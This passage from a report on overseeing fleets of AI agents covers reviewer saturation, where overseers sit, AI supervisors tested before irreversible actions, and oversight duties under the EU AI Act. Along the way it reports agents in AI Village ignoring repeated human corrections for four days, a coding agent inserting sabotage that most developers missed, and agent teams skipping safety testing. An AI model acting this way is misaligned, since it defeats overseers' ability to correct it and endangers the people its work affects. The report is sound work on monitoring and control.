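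They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, replying that an agent acts, whereas a search engine only returns results for a person to evaluate. The evidence on whether people adapt is mixed. Experience with agents did not help people find silent defects, but a single round of feedback apparently did. They also argue that better tools are necessary but will not solve the problem alone. The checklist finding supports this, since the checklist made people faster and more confident but did not help them catch more errors.

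### Which links fail without distance

The 71 silent defects give rough rates for each step in the chain of noticing, judging, deciding and acting. In 35 cases (49%), participants produced evidence of the defect through a check aimed at the task's requirements. They recognized what the evidence meant in 30 of those 35 cases (86%) and fixed the defect in 26 of those 30 (87%). Two more defects were fixed in other ways.

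Participants were much worse at noticing evidence of defects than at interpreting it or making repairs. They would have fixed about half of the defects if they had interpreted and repaired everything perfectly but still found evidence in only 35 cases, and about three-quarters if they had found evidence every time but interpreted and repaired no better than they did.

Judging an agent's work depends more on what the overseer knows. Five participants had the evidence on the screen and misread it, and the developer who was new to Go could read every line but couldn't tell good code from bad.

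People can notice and understand a problem and still fail to act on it. One of Magentic-UI's users saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website, remarked that this defeated the purpose, and trusted it anyway. Some people also choose not to look. An interviewee in the silent-defect study said their failure to check was "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. None of these studies measured moral engagement, and the people a faulty refund would affect never appeared on the screen.

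Acting was the most dependable link, because the user has full authority and the controls within reach. Even so, some developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that correcting an agent halfway through a task seldom worked, so they stopped it and started again. Users can intervene at any time but often don't notice that they need to. Vay's remote drivers had the opposite problem, in that they usually saw the stop sign but braked too late.

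None of these studies compared a user in the session with a reviewer somewhere else. A reviewer in another city could read the same plan, record and code, and would lose little information by working remotely. They would know less about what the user had wanted, which matters because many of the agents' errors were unstated assumptions about what the user wanted. But they would also have less reason to want the work approved.

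## Supervising fleets of AI agents

A company may run so many AI agents that nobody can read most of what they do. It then has to decide who checks which small part of the work, and whom those people report to.

A hypothetical online retailer has 500 agents that issue refunds, pay suppliers and update the company's software. Each agent completes 20 tasks a day, for a total of 10,000. The overseers could belong to the teams that use the agents, to one central operations team, or to a separate organization, such as the model's developer or an outside auditor.

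### Three places for the overseer

The refunds team knows what its agents' work is for. If the company promised extra compensation during a courier strike, the team can tell that an unusually large refund is correct. But the team also wants to clear its queue, and it sees only its own agents.

A central team might notice that refunds rose by a third on the day the retailer switched to a new model, but its staff would have to look up or ask what the retailer had promised its customers about the strike. The model's developer is even further away. Developers monitor the use of their models centrally and can compare many businesses, so they may be the first to learn that agents everywhere are misreading the same kind of file, but they don't know what this retailer promised.

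| | Team that uses the agents | Central operations team | Developer or outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows best | What the task is for | What is happening across the fleet | How similar agents behave elsewhere |
| Can easily miss | Problems that begin in other teams | Local exceptions | Local exceptions and recent changes |
| Can stop | Its own agents | Any of the company's agents | Whatever the contract allows |
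| Reason to let a problem pass | Wants the work finished | Has targets for speed and running time | Wants to keep the customer |

An outside auditor whom the retailer chooses and pays has the same reason to be lenient as the auditors under Gujarat's old system.

Overseers have less authority over agents that belong to other companies. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, that a company can control a whole system of agents only if it governs all of them. If a retailer's purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent, the retailer can stop only its own agent.

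### Distance without a site

Physical distance means very little here, because a refund takes effect in a payment system that is no closer to one of the retailer's offices than to another. Network delay hardly matters either, because a reviewer needs minutes to understand a case.

Reading causes the more serious delay. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of coding agents that produced 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, while an average adult reads about five. If all 500 agents wrote nonstop at the slower speed, about 3,200 people would have to read nonstop to keep up. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) accordingly treats overseeing agents as a problem of allocating attention rather than giving commands.

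Software makes up for some of this by keeping records. An engineer can log everything an agent read and did, whereas a doctor can't return to a bedside as it was an hour ago. The engineer can sometimes also restore the system to an earlier state and let the agent try again. But in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents and judged that restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in only 35. In most of the others, the agents would have gone back to the same faulty plan or policy. Restoring an agent also doesn't recover money it has already sent.

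Copies of one model can also fail together. If 500 agents run on the same model, all of them may misread a new date format on the same morning, whereas two tired nurses seldom make the same mistake at once. Agents can also fail together because they share a service. Wang and colleagues scanned one set of 58 failed runs and found that in 26 of them, a content filter at the model's provider had shut down the coordinating agent. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A reviewer who read only the answers might never have realized that these 26 failures had the same cause.

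### Which earlier findings carry over

Distant reviewers of AI agents also lose context, and they are most likely to lack the reason somebody wanted the task done. More data won't necessarily help. Wang and colleagues found that in 72% of failed runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The errors were typically introduced about a fifth of the way through the run. An AI model did this analysis, so the figures depend on its judgment, but they suggest that pointing out contradictions early would help a reviewer more than providing a complete log at the end.

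The findings on moral engagement are harder to apply because nobody who reviews an agent sits beside the customer. Reviewers in all three placements probably see the customer only as an order number on a screen. Refunds staff who also answer the phone may take customers' problems more seriously than people who read logs all day. That would fit the laboratory finding that relationships and a clear view matter more than physical distance, but it is only a guess by analogy.

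An overseer's authority matters with agents much as it does in remote intensive care, because agents can also fail to follow advice. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with a matching name, and the others treated the file as proof that the list existed. Humans repeatedly told them it didn't, but four agents searched for it for four days, until a person ended the search. Newer models may accept correction more readily, but an overseer who can only send messages has little control over agents that ignore them.

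The benefits of pooling overseers apply less fully to AI agents. A shared desk shortens waits, as it does at a robotaxi company, but only if anyone at the desk can answer any question. Most remote assistants can recognize a blocked lane, but a refunds specialist can't necessarily judge a change to a database. Requests from copies of one model are also less likely to arrive independently, which reduces the benefit of pooling.

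Independence probably needs the least adjustment, because it depends on overseers' incentives rather than on what they oversee. Unlike Gujarat's factories, agents don't pay their auditors, but the managers who want the agents' work finished may choose the reviewers, set their targets and decide on their promotions.

### How many agents one person can follow

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers and researchers who run several coding agents at once, most commonly three. None had run more than eight in an ordinary setup, although one had given small, separate jobs to 20 agents in the cloud. They forgot what they had asked each agent to do, and often discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer without anyone noticing. One developer found that when agents worked on overlapping code, reconciling their changes took longer than doing the jobs in sequence.

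The team then built a dashboard that plans the work, logs each session and highlights agents that need attention. Sixteen developers did short coding jobs with and without it.

| | Usual setup | With the dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once, on average | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Jobs finished per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| People who finished all six jobs | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Agents people felt comfortable supervising | 2.6 | 4.0 |

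Participants did not report having significantly more control or being significantly better able to redirect an agent. The dashboard helped them keep track of work, but not necessarily judge it. If each person followed four agents, the retailer would need 125 people to follow all 500 live.

According to *GURU* (2026), field studies by Adams and colleagues found that one person could supervise 100 robots of different kinds, but that the person's workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that researchers still have to establish how many AI agents one expert can reliably oversee, and that the number will probably vary with the goal and the field. Autonomy makes this question more pressing because, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), it can give each supervisor more to cover and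 less time to intervene.

### When reviewers run out of time

Reid and colleagues call it "oversight saturation" when agents act faster than their overseers can review. They expect it to lead to reflexive approval and fading skills, which Mitchell and colleagues also describe. This can go on for months before anything visibly fails, because a saturated reviewer still clears the queue, just as an efficient one does.

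Reid and colleagues mainly recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer, with separate limits for different levels of risk. The company would track how long cases have been waiting, how long reviewers spend on each one, how often they overrule an agent and how many planted errors they catch. When the workload passes the limit, the company would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. Reid and colleagues also recommend reserving some decisions for people, so that they stay in practice. These recommendations have not been tested, but they fit Anthropic's finding that people blocked far fewer dangerous commands after 50 approval requests.

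How much review a company needs depends on more than how accurate its agents are. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, had 16 AI systems audit 750 medical cases, answering questions such as whether a patient's kidneys had suffered after a CT scan. Each system gave its confidence in every answer. Answers below a confidence threshold would go to a human, and the rest would stand. If *c* is the share that stands, *a* the accuracy of that share, and *h* the accuracy of human review, then

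Reliability = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. For the systems to qualify at 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong. Across the 16 systems, accuracy barely correlated with how well confidence separated right answers from wrong. Wang and colleagues cite this result as evidence that companies can measure the cost of oversight.

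If the retailer's tasks followed the same pattern, the two systems would send reviewers 3,920 and 2,960 cases a day. At six minutes a case, the difference would be 96 hours of work a day. A standard of 76% is also low for paying invoices.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, that human review gives the right answer 90% of the time, which means that no amount of review could raise reliability above 90%. Saturating reviewers with work would undermine this assumption. Suppose 70% of answers are accepted without review, and 80% of those are right. If reviewers are right 90% of the time on the rest, reliability is 83%. If overwork reduces their accuracy to 70%, reliability falls to 77%, although the company pays for the same number of reviews.

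### AI supervisors

Since people can't read everything, companies can use another AI model to check each important action. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested five such supervisors on 87 recorded runs in a simulated retailer's back office. Of these, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success, and the supervisors weren't told which. Before each irreversible step, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could let the agent proceed or, once per run, replace the step with a different one.

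Canale and Soulis then restored the simulation to that point and let the agent finish five times with the replacement and five times with its original step. The difference in success rate shows how much the supervisor helped, after allowing for agents that would have recovered anyway. The net score averages the effect over all 87 runs and subtracts five points for each interruption.

| Supervisor | Added success in failing runs (points) | False alarms in 25 good runs | Net damage prevented (points) |
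|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 | 2 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 | 3 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 | 1 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 | 8 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 | 3 | 18.1 |

Every supervisor intervened in nearly all the failing runs but rescued fewer than half of them. Raising an alarm was easier than choosing the right correction. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points higher on the same runs when it saw the whole run afterward and knew that it had failed. During live runs, it tended to step in early and make the agent read a document, but the agent could still repeat its mistake afterward. A separate body that investigates failures well may therefore not be the right one to prevent them.

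False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real fleet, where most runs succeed. Suppose 5% of the retailer's 10,000 daily tasks are heading for failure. At Gemini's rates, the supervisor would raise about 480 correct alarms and 760 false ones. At GPT-6 Luna's rates, it would raise about 3,000 false ones. The test included only 25 good runs, so the true rates could be quite different. In the simulation, false alarms did almost no harm because the agent usually finished the task anyway, but they would take up a lot of staff time if each one went to a person.

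People may not act on an alarm even when it is correct. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% missed sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. When a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% still accepted the malicious code.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) objects that AI monitors face the same risks as the agents they watch, and that monitoring finds problems without preventing them. The supervisors in ReplayRCA could change what happened, which partly answers the objection about prevention. The results are also somewhat reassuring about shared risks, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was one of the two best supervisors even though it had produced 41 of the 62 failing runs. A copy of a model can therefore catch many of that model's unintentional mistakes, but the experiment did not include agents that were trying to deceive anyone.

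### When no agent is responsible for the whole

Teams of agents can also neglect a problem that each agent would have dealt with alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to single agents and to teams running on the same model. One job was to write software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 a patient, but it could not do both. In each team, a manager agent divided the programming among eight others.

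With three of the five models, the teams' software had a sepsis detection rate 35 to 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. With the other two, the gap was about five points or less. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. The single agent's average advantage was 24 points, which fell to 4 after the researchers accounted for those three behaviors. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when they find it in human bystanders.

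The gap did not close when agents reviewed each other's code, when every agent was responsible for the safety of the whole program, or when agents had to report concerns to the manager. A rule about reporting concerns does little if nobody is testing the whole program. Naming one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, worked well with three of the models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written list of safety requirements.

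The combination also worked best when teams built a news recommender, though the gaps were smaller and diffusion of responsibility explained less of them. In a third set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Only one model showed a clear gap on these tasks, and with that model, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command was enough to raise the team's ethics score above a single agent's.

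Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's Claude models, and the safety lead was itself an AI agent. Their results are direct evidence about how to organize agents, but only an analogy for humans overseeing a fleet. Milgram found a similar pattern in people, who were more likely to continue the experiment when somebody else pressed the shock switches.

### What European law asks of overseers

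Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for faults, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also remain aware of the tendency to trust automated output too much. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

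Neither article specifies where overseers should be located, whom they should work for, or how many systems one person may cover. All three placements could comply, provided the overseers have enough information and a working way to stop the system. A central team that has a stop button but handles 4,000 cases a day might seem to comply on a quick reading of the law, but it would have trouble showing that its oversight was effective.

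The rules apply only to uses that are high-risk under the law. The retailer's refund agents would probably fall outside them, but an agent that screened job applicants would normally be covered. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect in July 2026 and postponed these duties, The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

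### A design for 500 agents

The retailer doesn't have to choose a single placement. It can give each kind of decision to the people best placed to make it.

Small, reversible actions go ahead after an automatic check. An AI supervisor examines every irreversible action. It can correct low-stakes ones itself but must pass high-stakes ones to a person. Questions about a task's purpose go to the team that assigned it. Technical faults, security problems and any problem that appears in several teams go to the central desk. A separate reviewer, who reports to the board, rechecks 50 randomly chosen finished tasks a day and hears complaints that a team has ignored a problem.

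As with robotaxis, human review can't depend only on the agents' own doubts. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a system that asks the user about unresolved choices in a plan and has the agent review its results after ten uses of a tool or five minutes of work. The retailer can schedule reviews in the same way but send some of the results to people. It should also enforce spending limits in its payment software instead of relying on prompts alone. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they felt they had little control over their agents, and most relied mainly on prompts to direct them.

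Suppose the company plans for 600 escalations a day, with 450 for the teams and 150 for the central desk. At six minutes each, they take 60 hours to review. If nobody reviews for more than three hours a day, the company needs 15 trained reviewers in the teams and five at the desk. This staffing is enough only if most tasks skip human review, so the company has to know from past cases which ones can safely do so. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the related point that a review percentage isn't a usable policy until somebody works out how many cases it means.

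**What travels with each escalation.** The reviewer gets one page that states:

- what the person who assigned the task wanted, in that person's own words
- what the agent is about to do, whom it affects and whether anyone can undo it
- what the agent assumed, and any evidence in the record against it
- how many other agents have raised the same question today
- what will happen if nobody answers

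Reviewers can open the full log with one click. For high-stakes decisions, they write down their own judgment before seeing the agent's recommendation, a practice *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also advises.

**Who may stop an agent.** Anyone in a team can pause that team's agents without asking permission. The lead on duty at the central desk is the named person responsible for the fleet's safety during that shift, and can pause any agent, or every agent that runs on a particular model. The separate reviewer can order a pause but can't run the agents. Stopping an agent also stops any others it has started, as Reid and colleagues recommend, so that they don't keep working unnoticed. After a safety stop, someone outside the team that wants the work finished must approve the restart.

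To handle surges, the desk's software groups escalations by cause, so the lead can answer a question once for 300 agents. The lead tries the answer on a few agents and checks the results before applying it to the rest. If the queue passes a set limit, low-priority agents pause automatically and irreversible actions wait. Reviewers from the teams, who regularly take shifts at the desk, come in as a reserve. The company rehearses this twice a year, including for a day when the model's provider is unavailable.

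| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Nobody follows more than about four agents live | Evidence from one small trial with programmers |
| A daily limit on reviewing | Evidence that approvals get less careful over a session, but the three-hour figure is a guess |
| An AI supervisor before irreversible actions | Evidence from one simulated back office |
| Measuring how well each model's confidence predicts its errors | Evidence from medical audits |
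| One named lead and written safety requirements | Evidence for teams of AI agents, analogy for people |
| Questions about purpose go to the team | Analogy with the local experts in Chicago |
| Grouping identical questions and limiting demand | Analogy with robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut |
| Reviewers take shifts at the central desk | Analogy with remote intensive care |
| Random rechecks by someone the teams don't choose | Analogy with Gujarat's pollution audits |
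| Easy to pause, harder to restart | Analogy with auditing and aircraft certification |

The retailer could test the least certain of these choices on its own escalations. For a month, it could send a random half of the questions about purpose to the teams and the other half to the central desk, with the same page of context and the same planted errors in both. If the desk caught as many errors as the teams and rejected no more good work, the retailer could pool those questions too.
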